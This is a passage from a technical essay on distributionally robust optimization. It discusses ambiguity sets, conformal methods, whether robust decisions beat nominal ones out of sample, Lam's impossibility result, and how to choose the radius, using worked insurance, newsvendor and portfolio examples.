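Suppose we lower the certificate for A to 4.5 for samples with about 30% breakdowns. If the true q is 0.49, the risk of A is 4.9, so the certificate is too low in all of those samples. The divergence between such a sample and a q of 0.49 is only 0.0745. By Sanov's theorem, a standard result about unlikely samples, the probability of seeing one falls roughly as e^(−0.0745N), which is slower than required. The same argument rules out any certificate below 5, because some q just under 0.5 will always make it fail too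 often.

This optimality requires giving up consistency. Because the divergence limit does not depend on N, the ball never shrinks. If the true q is 0.3, the upper limit stays near 0.5 even after a million observations, and A keeps a worst-case risk of about 5. The owner therefore keeps paying 4 for full cover, even though leaving the machine uninsured would cost 3 on average. Bennouna and Van Parys (2021) recover consistency by letting the failure probability fall more slowly than exponentially, so the ball can shrink.

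The result therefore supports the worst-case rule only for someone who wants the failure probability to fall exponentially. A decision-maker who accepts 95% reliability at every sample size can use a ball that shrinks with N and obtain a much lower certificate. However, the argument does not assume an adversary or an aversion to ambiguity. The supremum over a set of distributions solves the purely statistical problem of finding the lowest estimate that is rarely too low.

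### Conformal ambiguity sets

All the guarantees so far assume that one unknown distribution governs every outcome, so a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of it. Zhang and Zhu (2026) drop this assumption in *Conformal-DRO*. They consider cases such as patients with identical medical records who respond differently to a drug because of an unrecorded disease subtype. Each patient has their own distribution of outcomes, and the analyst observes only one outcome per patient.

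Suppose that half the machines have a breakdown probability of 0.1 and the other half 0.5, and that nobody can tell them apart. A large sample gives an estimate close to 0.3, and an ambiguity set that shrinks around 0.3 eventually contains neither 0.1 nor 0.5. The certificate for leaving a machine uninsured approaches 3, but the risk is 5 for half of the machines. An owner of many machines who cares only about the average cost can accept this, but an owner of one machine may want a bound that holds for that machine.

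Zhang and Zhu start from conformal prediction, which constructs a region likely to contain the next outcome. The analyst scores each of n past outcomes by how unusual it was and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The region contains every outcome whose score would be no higher than the one at position (n + 1)(1 − γ), rounded up. If the next case is exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that their order carries no information, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The region therefore contains the next outcome with probability at least 1 − γ.

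The step from outcomes to distributions uses Markov's inequality. Let Q be the unknown distribution for the next case, and let its leakage be the probability it assigns to outcomes outside the region. Averaged over cases, the leakage equals the probability that the next outcome falls outside the region, which is at most γ. Since the leakage is non-negative, the inequality implies that it exceeds γ/α with probability at most α. The ambiguity set of all distributions with leakage at most γ/α therefore contains Q with probability at least 1 − α. By the same proof as before, the worst-case optimal risk is then a certificate for the next case with probability at least 1 − α. This holds for any sample size and does not require estimating the individual distributions.

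For example, take γ = 0.02 and α = 0.2, so that the worst-case distribution can put up to 10% of the probability outside the region. A useful region at this level needs at least 49 past outcomes. Suppose that the region for a newsvendor's demand runs from 60 to 140, that demand is always between 0 and 200, and that each unsold unit costs 1 and each unit of unmet demand costs 4. The robust order is 124. Its highest cost is 64 inside the region, at a demand of 60 or 140, and 304 outside it, at a demand of 200. The worst-case optimal risk is therefore 0.9 × 64 + 0.1 × 304 = 88. Without an upper limit on demand, the worst-case risk of every order would be infinite.

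Zhang and Zhu refine the set by combining several nested regions. Probability placed on outcomes further out then counts more towards the set's limit, so the worst-case distribution can no longer put the full 10% on the most extreme demand. The analyst must choose the weights of the regions without using the data that set their boundaries, as with the data split of Schuurmans and Patrinos.

The conformal sets had a coverage target of 80% in a simulated newsvendor problem with two products, where an unobserved event changed the distribution of demand. They contained the true distribution for the next case 93% to 95% of the time, and the certificate held every time. A Wasserstein ball around the average distribution contained the true distribution only 35% of the time, although its certificate still held 85% of the time. The conformal sets exceeded their target because Markov's inequality is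 usually loose. The decisions with safer certificates had a higher excess risk.

*Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, also from 2026, argues that without repeated observations in the same context or strong structural assumptions, there is no distribution-free guarantee that such a set contains the distribution for a given context. This is compatible with Zhang and Zhu's guarantee because theirs is an average over contexts as well as samples. With a target of 80%, the set could contain the true distribution for every patient in a group that makes up 80% of the population and for none of the others.

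## Whether robust decisions do better on new data

A valid certificate limits the out-of-sample risk of the chosen decision, but another decision might have had a much lower risk. Suppose the true breakdown probability is 0.2, and the machine's owner, who assumes a range of 0.1 to 0.5, buys full cover. The worst-case optimal risk of 4 is a correct bound because full cover costs exactly 4, but going uninsured would have cost 2 on average.

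In their 2019 tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues express the hope that minimising the worst-case risk lowers the risk throughout the ambiguity set. This cannot hold in general if the comparison is with the nominal decision. If the set contains the nominal distribution, the nominal decision has the lowest possible risk there by definition, and the robust decision can at best tie. Under the nominal decision's worst-case distribution, the robust decision does at least as well, because its risk anywhere in the set never exceeds the worst-case optimal risk. Which decision does better on new data therefore depends on where in the set the true distribution lies.

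The tutorial also describes robust methods as under-promising and over-delivering. This description compares a decision's cost with the method's own forecast, not with the cost of another decision. At q = 0.2, the uninsured owner also pays less than forecast, 2 instead of 3.

The table shows averages over all possible samples of ten. The nominal rule is to buy full cover after four or more breakdowns. The robust rule adds a margin of 0.2 to the estimated probability, which means buying cover after two or more.

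| True q | Optimal risk | Average risk, nominal rule | Average risk, robust rule | Nominal forecast high enough | Robust certificate high enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.04 | 1.79 | 65% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2.24 | 3.25 | 62% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3.35 | 3.85 | 62% | 97% |
| 0.45 | 4 | 4.13 | 4.01 | 73% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4.17 | 4.01 | 83% | 99% |

The robust certificate is more reliable than the nominal forecast in every row. The robust rule has a lower average risk only when q is above 0.4, and then by at most about 0.2. At q = 0.2, its average risk is higher by 1.

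### A simulated market with ten assets

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tested both hopes on simulated portfolios. Each of ten assets has a normally distributed yearly return, made up of a small shock common to all assets and a component of its own. The mean returns run from 3% to 30%, and the standard deviations of the separate components from 2.5% to 25%, so the assets with higher mean returns are also riskier.

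The investor minimises the average loss plus ten times the average of the worst 20% of losses. This becomes an ordinary expected loss if the investor also chooses the threshold above which losses count as bad. Each extra percentage point of loss then counts once below the threshold and 51 times above it. With 30 observations, the estimate of the bad losses depends on only about six of them, so the optimizer's curse can be large.

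Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn used a type-1 Wasserstein ball around the sample as the ambiguity set. They drew 200 training sets of each size (30, 300 and 3,000 observations) and computed the robust portfolio for a range of radii. Because they had chosen the true distribution, they could calculate each portfolio's out-of-sample risk exactly.

As the radius grew from zero, the average out-of-sample risk fell until the radius reached a critical value, then rose. The reliability of the certificate never fell as the radius grew, and it rose sharply towards 100% near the same critical value. A moderate radius therefore improved both the forecast and the decision in this market. Both improvements stopped at about the same radius in every simulation, but Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn could not prove that this always happens.

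Past the critical radius, the certificate becomes barely more reliable and the decision gets worse. For very large radii, the robust portfolio approaches an equal split among the ten assets, regardless of the data. In this market, the equal split has a risk of about −1.07, while the best portfolio's is about −1.35 (a negative loss is a gain). An investor who chooses a very large radius therefore gets a highly reliable certificate but gives up about a fifth of the attainable gain.

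In practice, the investor has to pick the radius without knowing the true distribution. When Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn picked it by holding back 20% of the data for validation, the robust portfolios still tended to have lower out-of-sample risk than the nominal ones. The robust portfolios also tended to beat those from a rival robust method.

An investor can obtain a certificate without making a robust decision. In a further experiment, the investor kept the nominal portfolio and added a margin to its forecast risk, choosing the margin by resampling the data. This certificate came close to its reliability targets of 75% and 90%, while the certificates of the robust portfolios held more often than intended. Someone who only wants a reliable risk budget can therefore correct the forecast without changing the decision.

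These results come from one market with normal returns and a loss that puts heavy weight on bad years. With other losses, robust decisions can be no better than nominal ones. In the newsvendor problem with a Wasserstein ball, for example, the robust and nominal orders can be identical at every radius. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suggest that this could explain why nominal decisions do surprisingly well in such problems.

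### What a little robustness changes

Suppose a planner guesses how long a job will take, and the loss is the squared error of the guess. Job durations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so most jobs are short and a few are very long. The best guess is 1, which has a risk of 1. The loss varies a great deal from job to job, with a variance of 8.

If the planner raises the guess to 1.1, the risk rises by 1%, to 1.01, but the variance of the loss falls by 9.5%, to 7.24. At 1.2, the risk is 4% higher and the variance 18% lower than at the best guess. The risk changes slowly at first because its slope is zero at the best guess, while the variance has a nonzero slope there.

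A robust planner also guesses high. The largest losses come from the longest jobs, so nature makes long jobs more common. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, studied this effect in general. In their version, nature may choose any reweighting of the sample but pays a penalty for moving away from it, and a parameter δ sets how cheap it is to move. At δ = 0 the decision is the nominal one. For small δ and a suitably scaled penalty, the worst-case value of a decision is approximately

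nominal risk + (δ/2) × (variance of the loss in the sample).

When the loss is smooth and strictly convex and the sample is large, a small δ lowers the variance of the out-of-sample loss by an amount proportional to δ. It changes the average loss by an amount proportional to δ², plus an adjustment proportional to δ/n, where n is the sample size. The adjustment can be positive or negative, so the robust decision sometimes has the lower average loss as well, but this advantage disappears as the sample grows.

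Two of their examples differ in just this way. In a logistic regression on 569 breast cancer cases, a δ of 0.2 improved the average out-of-sample fit by about 1.1% and reduced its variance by 33%. At δ = 0.4 the average fit was the same as without robustness, and the variance was almost 40% lower. In a portfolio problem with ten industry portfolios and only 50 months of returns, no amount of robustness improved the investor's average utility, although the distribution was very poorly known. A δ of 3 reduced the variance of utility by 42% and cost only 0.07% of average utility. (Gotoh and colleagues estimated all of these figures by resampling the data.)

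Whether lower variance is worth having depends on the use. Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, argues that the loss function should already include any dislike of variable losses. The investor's utility function in the portfolio example already penalises variable returns, so there is no obvious reason to penalise them again. Lam also points out that the variance of an average over many uses shrinks as the number of uses grows. A hospital that applies the same classifier to 10,000 patients will hardly notice a 33% cut in the variance for each patient.

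Gotoh and colleagues value low variance for a different reason. If the loss has a wide spread, a small error in the probabilities of extreme outcomes can change the expected loss a lot. A decision whose loss varies less is less sensitive to such errors, which matters even to someone who cares only about the average loss.

### Lam's limit on improvement

Lam asked whether any robust or regularised method can reliably achieve a lower true risk than the nominal one when data are plentiful. The result covers methods with a tuning parameter λ, such as a radius or the strength of a penalty, that reduce to the nominal method at λ = 0. The n observations are independent draws from the distribution that will also govern future outcomes. The number of decision variables stays fixed as n grows, and λ falls to zero at any rate. There are three further assumptions:

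- The best decision d* is at a smooth minimum of the true risk. The gradient is zero there, and the matrix H of second derivatives is positive semidefinite, meaning that the risk does not curve downwards in any direction.
- For large n and small λ, the chosen decision differs from d* by an average of n independent terms, one per observation, plus λK, plus a remainder that is negligible next to 1/√n + λ. The terms have finite variances and covariances. The fixed vector K is the direction in which the method pushes the decision.
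- The number KᵀHK is not zero, so a push in the direction K raises the true risk.

Under these assumptions, let G₀ be the regret of the nominal decision and G the regret of the robust one. In the large-sample limit,

E[u(nG₀)] ≤ E[u(nG)]

for every convex function u that never decreases. With u(x) = x, the nominal decision has an average regret at least as low as the robust one. With u(x) = x², the same holds for the average squared regret, so robustness does not buy protection against occasional large regrets either.

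The planner's problem shows why. The nominal guess is the sample mean, and its error is approximately Y/√n, where Y is a standard normal variable. A robust method adds λK to the guess. Regret in this problem is the squared error of the guess as an estimate of the true mean, so the robust guess has a regret of about

Y²/n + 2λKY/√n + λ²K².

The first term is the nominal regret. The second averages to zero, because Y is as likely to be positive as negative, and the third is always positive. With a hundred jobs and a push of 0.05, the average regret rises from 0.0100 to 0.0125. The robust guess is still closer in about 40% of samples, but on average it loses more in the other samples than it gains in these.

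A push that shrinks faster than 1/√n soon makes no difference, and one that shrinks more slowly eventually accounts for nearly all the regret. With 10,000 jobs, a push of 0.1 would raise the average regret from 0.0001 to 0.0101.

Lam verifies the assumptions for common penalties, f-divergence balls and type-1 Wasserstein balls, each under additional regularity conditions. The result also extends to problems with constraints, if the method meets the same constraints exactly as the best decision does. It does not cover Scarf's ambiguity set, which fixes only the mean and standard deviation, because that set does not shrink to the sample. Lam notes that decisions based on such sets generally do not converge to the best decision.

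The theorem is about regret and does not affect the certificates. Lam accepts that a reliable upper bound can be worth having when the stakes are high, but argues that the true risk is a more direct measure of a decision's quality.

### Where the limit does not apply

The planner's problem is smooth, has a single decision variable and allows for a large sample. Lam lists several situations that lack one or more of these features, where other methods can beat the nominal one. Some inventory rules beat it in small samples. With many decision variables, a penalty that favours simple solutions can help if the best solution is simple. In some problems without a smooth minimum, the regret of the nominal decision shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, and using a divergence ball can speed this up to 1/n.

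Solving many problems at once can help too. Suppose an analyst estimates ten unrelated means, and each sample mean has an independent normal error with variance 1. The total squared error of the sample means averages 10. Stein's paradox is the classical result that moving all ten estimates towards a fixed point, by an amount that depends on the data, lowers this average whatever the true means are. The average falls to 2 if the fixed point matches the true means exactly, and stays just below 10 if it is far from them.

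In other problems, no rule does at least as well as the nominal rule under every true distribution and better under some. Basu, Nguyen and Sun (2019), in *Admissibility of solution estimators for stochastic optimization*, prove this property, called admissibility, for losses that are linear in the decision, with random coefficients and a compact set of decisions. A robust rule can then do better than the nominal rule under some distributions only if it does worse under others, as in the table for the machine.

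Robustness helped the simulated portfolios with both 30 and 3,000 observations. This is consistent with Lam's theorem, which rules out gains of the same order as the nominal regret but allows smaller ones. The useful radii in the simulations also shrank towards zero as the sample grew.

### When optimism does better

The adjustment proportional to δ/n can favour robustness or count against it. If it counts against robustness, the decision-maker can try a negative δ, which means planning for a favourable distribution near the sample instead of an adverse one. *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2021) shows that this optimistic decision is sometimes the one that beats the nominal decision, which comes from sample average approximation (SAA).

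One can work out the adjustment for the planner. To a first approximation, the robust guess is the sample mean plus δ times the average cubed deviation from that mean, which is large when the sample contains a few very long jobs. For exponential durations, the average regret is then about

1/n + 12δ/n + 4δ².

The middle term is positive for a robust planner because the two estimates move together. An unusually long job in the sample makes the mean too high and the average cubed deviation large, so the robust correction adds most when the guess is already too high. The best δ is −1.5/n, which lowers the average regret by 9/n², or about 0.9% with a thousand jobs.

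The sign reverses if the planner has to guess the probability of a breakdown, again with a squared error as the loss. If the true probability is 0.3, the average regret is about

0.21/n − 0.109δ/n + 0.0071δ².

A little robustness now helps. It moves the guess towards one half, as the cautious player did in Blesch and Eisenhauer's urn example. A sample with too many breakdowns gives a guess that is already closer to one half, so robustness raises that guess by less. This brings the guesses from different samples closer together. With a hundred observations, the best δ lowers average regret by about 2%.

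To choose the right sign, the planner would need to know features of the true distribution that are harder to estimate than its mean. The wrong sign would do more harm than the right one would do good, because the δ² term is positive either way. Optimism also has the opposite effect on the variance. Lowering the guess from 1 to 0.9 raises the variance of the planner's loss from 8 to 8.84, so the decision becomes more sensitive to errors in the tail.

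### When the distribution changes after training

Everything so far assumes that the new outcomes come from the same distribution as the sample. If the distribution changes, more data no longer bring the nominal decision closer to the best one, and Lam's argument no longer applies.

When the distribution changes, robustness helps if the change resembles the worst case in the ambiguity set. Suppose the planner knows from a very large sample that the mean duration is 1, and compares a nominal guess of 1 with a robust guess of 1.1. If the mean later rises to 1.3, the nominal guess has a regret of 0.09 and the robust guess 0.04. If it falls to 0.7, the regrets are 0.09 and 0.16. If both changes are equally likely, the robust guess has a slightly higher average regret, 0.10 against 0.09. To lower the average regret in this problem, an ambiguity set therefore needs to include some information about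 the direction of change, not just its size.

In classification, the proportions of different groups often change between the training data and new data. Suppose 5% of the training cases belong to a minority group. An ordinary classifier misclassifies 3% of the majority and 40% of the minority, while a robust one misclassifies 6% and 12%. At the original proportions, the ordinary classifier has the lower error rate, 4.9% against 6.3%. The robust classifier does better once the minority makes up more than about 10% of cases. At equal proportions, its error rate is 9%, compared with 21.5% for the ordinary classifier.

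In 2020, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They trained a network to minimise its highest average loss over a list of groups, such as pictures of water birds on land. At first this barely improved its results on test data. A large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, so the loss in every training group is close to zero and there is no loss left to trade off between groups. But the network can still do badly on new examples from a small group.

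The remedy was much stronger regularisation than usual, either a large penalty on the weights or stopping training early. The network could then no longer fit all the training data, so the choice of which groups to fit mattered again. With this change, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task, while average accuracy stayed high. The early failure also shows that a certificate can mislead when its ambiguity set varies only the sizes of the groups. Such a set treats the training loss within each group as exact, so it offers no protection against overfitting inside a group.

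For their portfolio problem, Gotoh and colleagues computed portfolios from real returns between April 1968 and June 1972 and tested them on three later periods, the last of which ended in March 1985. In all three, more robust portfolios had lower average utility and lower variance. The ball around the old data did not protect the average against changes in the market, though three periods are too few to show how often that happens.

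Zhang and Zhu found a similar trade-off in their 2026 simulation, where the safer certificates came with a higher excess risk.

### Choosing the radius from data

The radius that gives the lowest out-of-sample risk may not give a reliable certificate, so the decision-maker has to decide which matters more. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give a separate procedure for choosing the radius for each goal.

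To get a low out-of-sample risk, the analyst can hold back part of the data, use the rest to compute the robust decision for each of a list of radii, and keep the radius with the lowest average loss on the held-back part. With 30 observations and a fifth held back, the analyst judges portfolios on six outcomes, and the worst 20% of six is little more than one. Cross-validation is steadier. The analyst divides the data into five parts, holds back each part in turn to choose a radius, averages the five chosen radii, and solves the problem again with all the data. In the simulations, this lowered the out-of-sample risk slightly and made the certificates considerably more reliable, but required about five times the computation.

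To get a reliable certificate, the analyst uses the bootstrap, which draws new samples of the same size from the original observations, with replacement. Each new sample leaves out roughly a third of the observations. The analyst computes the robust decision and its certificate from the new sample and estimates the decision's true risk from the observations left out. For a target of 90% with 50 resamples, the analyst picks the smallest radius at which the certificate is at least as high as the estimated risk in 45 or more of them.

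The radii from these procedures shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the sample size. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn therefore consider the much slower theoretical rate for coverage too pessimistic in practice.

Gotoh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about conventional confidence levels. In their portfolio problem, ambiguity sets with 90%, 95% and 99% confidence corresponded to a δ of 55, 58 and 63. They instead plot the average and variance of the resampled results against δ, and stop increasing δ when reducing the variance further would considerably worsen the average. Here that point was between 2 and 5, so the standard confidence levels would all have given very cautious portfolios. Selecting δ by the average alone would have given δ = 0, which means no robustness.

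In another approach, the decision-maker sets a budget and picks the largest ambiguity set for which some decision still meets it. If the machine's owner can spend 3.5 on average, full cover at 4 is too expensive, but going uninsured stays within budget up to a radius of 0.05 around the estimate of 0.3. That radius is the largest error the budget allows for, and the owner then has to judge whether the estimate could be off by more.

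### What to check on held-out data

A practitioner can estimate the achieved risk by sample splitting. *Robust Sample Average Approximation* (Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus, 2014) describes a version for the nominal method that holds out half of the data. If the analyst also uses the held-out half to select a radius, the resulting estimate is no longer unbiased, because picking the best of 28 radii by validation loss is a case of the optimizer's curse. The analyst then needs a third set of outcomes for the final evaluation.

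The evaluation should use actual outcomes where possible. Bastani and colleagues found that when a decision is evaluated with a model that helped to choose it, the estimated gains can be large even when there are no real gains.

To measure how much loss robustness adds, the practitioner can apply the robust and nominal decisions to the same held-out outcomes and average the difference in loss. In the machine example, full cover loses 4 more than no insurance when the machine keeps running and 6 less when it breaks down. If the true q is 0.3, full cover loses 1 more on average, but the standard error of the estimate is 1.45 with ten held-out outcomes and 0.46 with a hundred. Ten outcomes are therefore too few to tell which decision is better, and even a hundred give only moderate evidence.

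The reliability of a certificate is harder to check, because it is how often the certificate holds over many samples, and one data set provides only one certificate. The practitioner can estimate it by resampling, as in the bootstrap procedure, or by counting how often the average loss after past decisions stayed at or below the certificate. If each past decision had only a few outcomes, some of the apparent failures will be due to chance, since a certificate bounds the expected loss, not the average of a few losses.

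A random split of the data doesn't test how the decisions perform when the distribution changes, because both parts come from the same period and the same places. To test that, the practitioner should hold out the most recent period, or a whole site or group of customers, and compare the decisions on the held-out data. The result is evidence about changes like those already in the records, and a different kind of change could reverse it.
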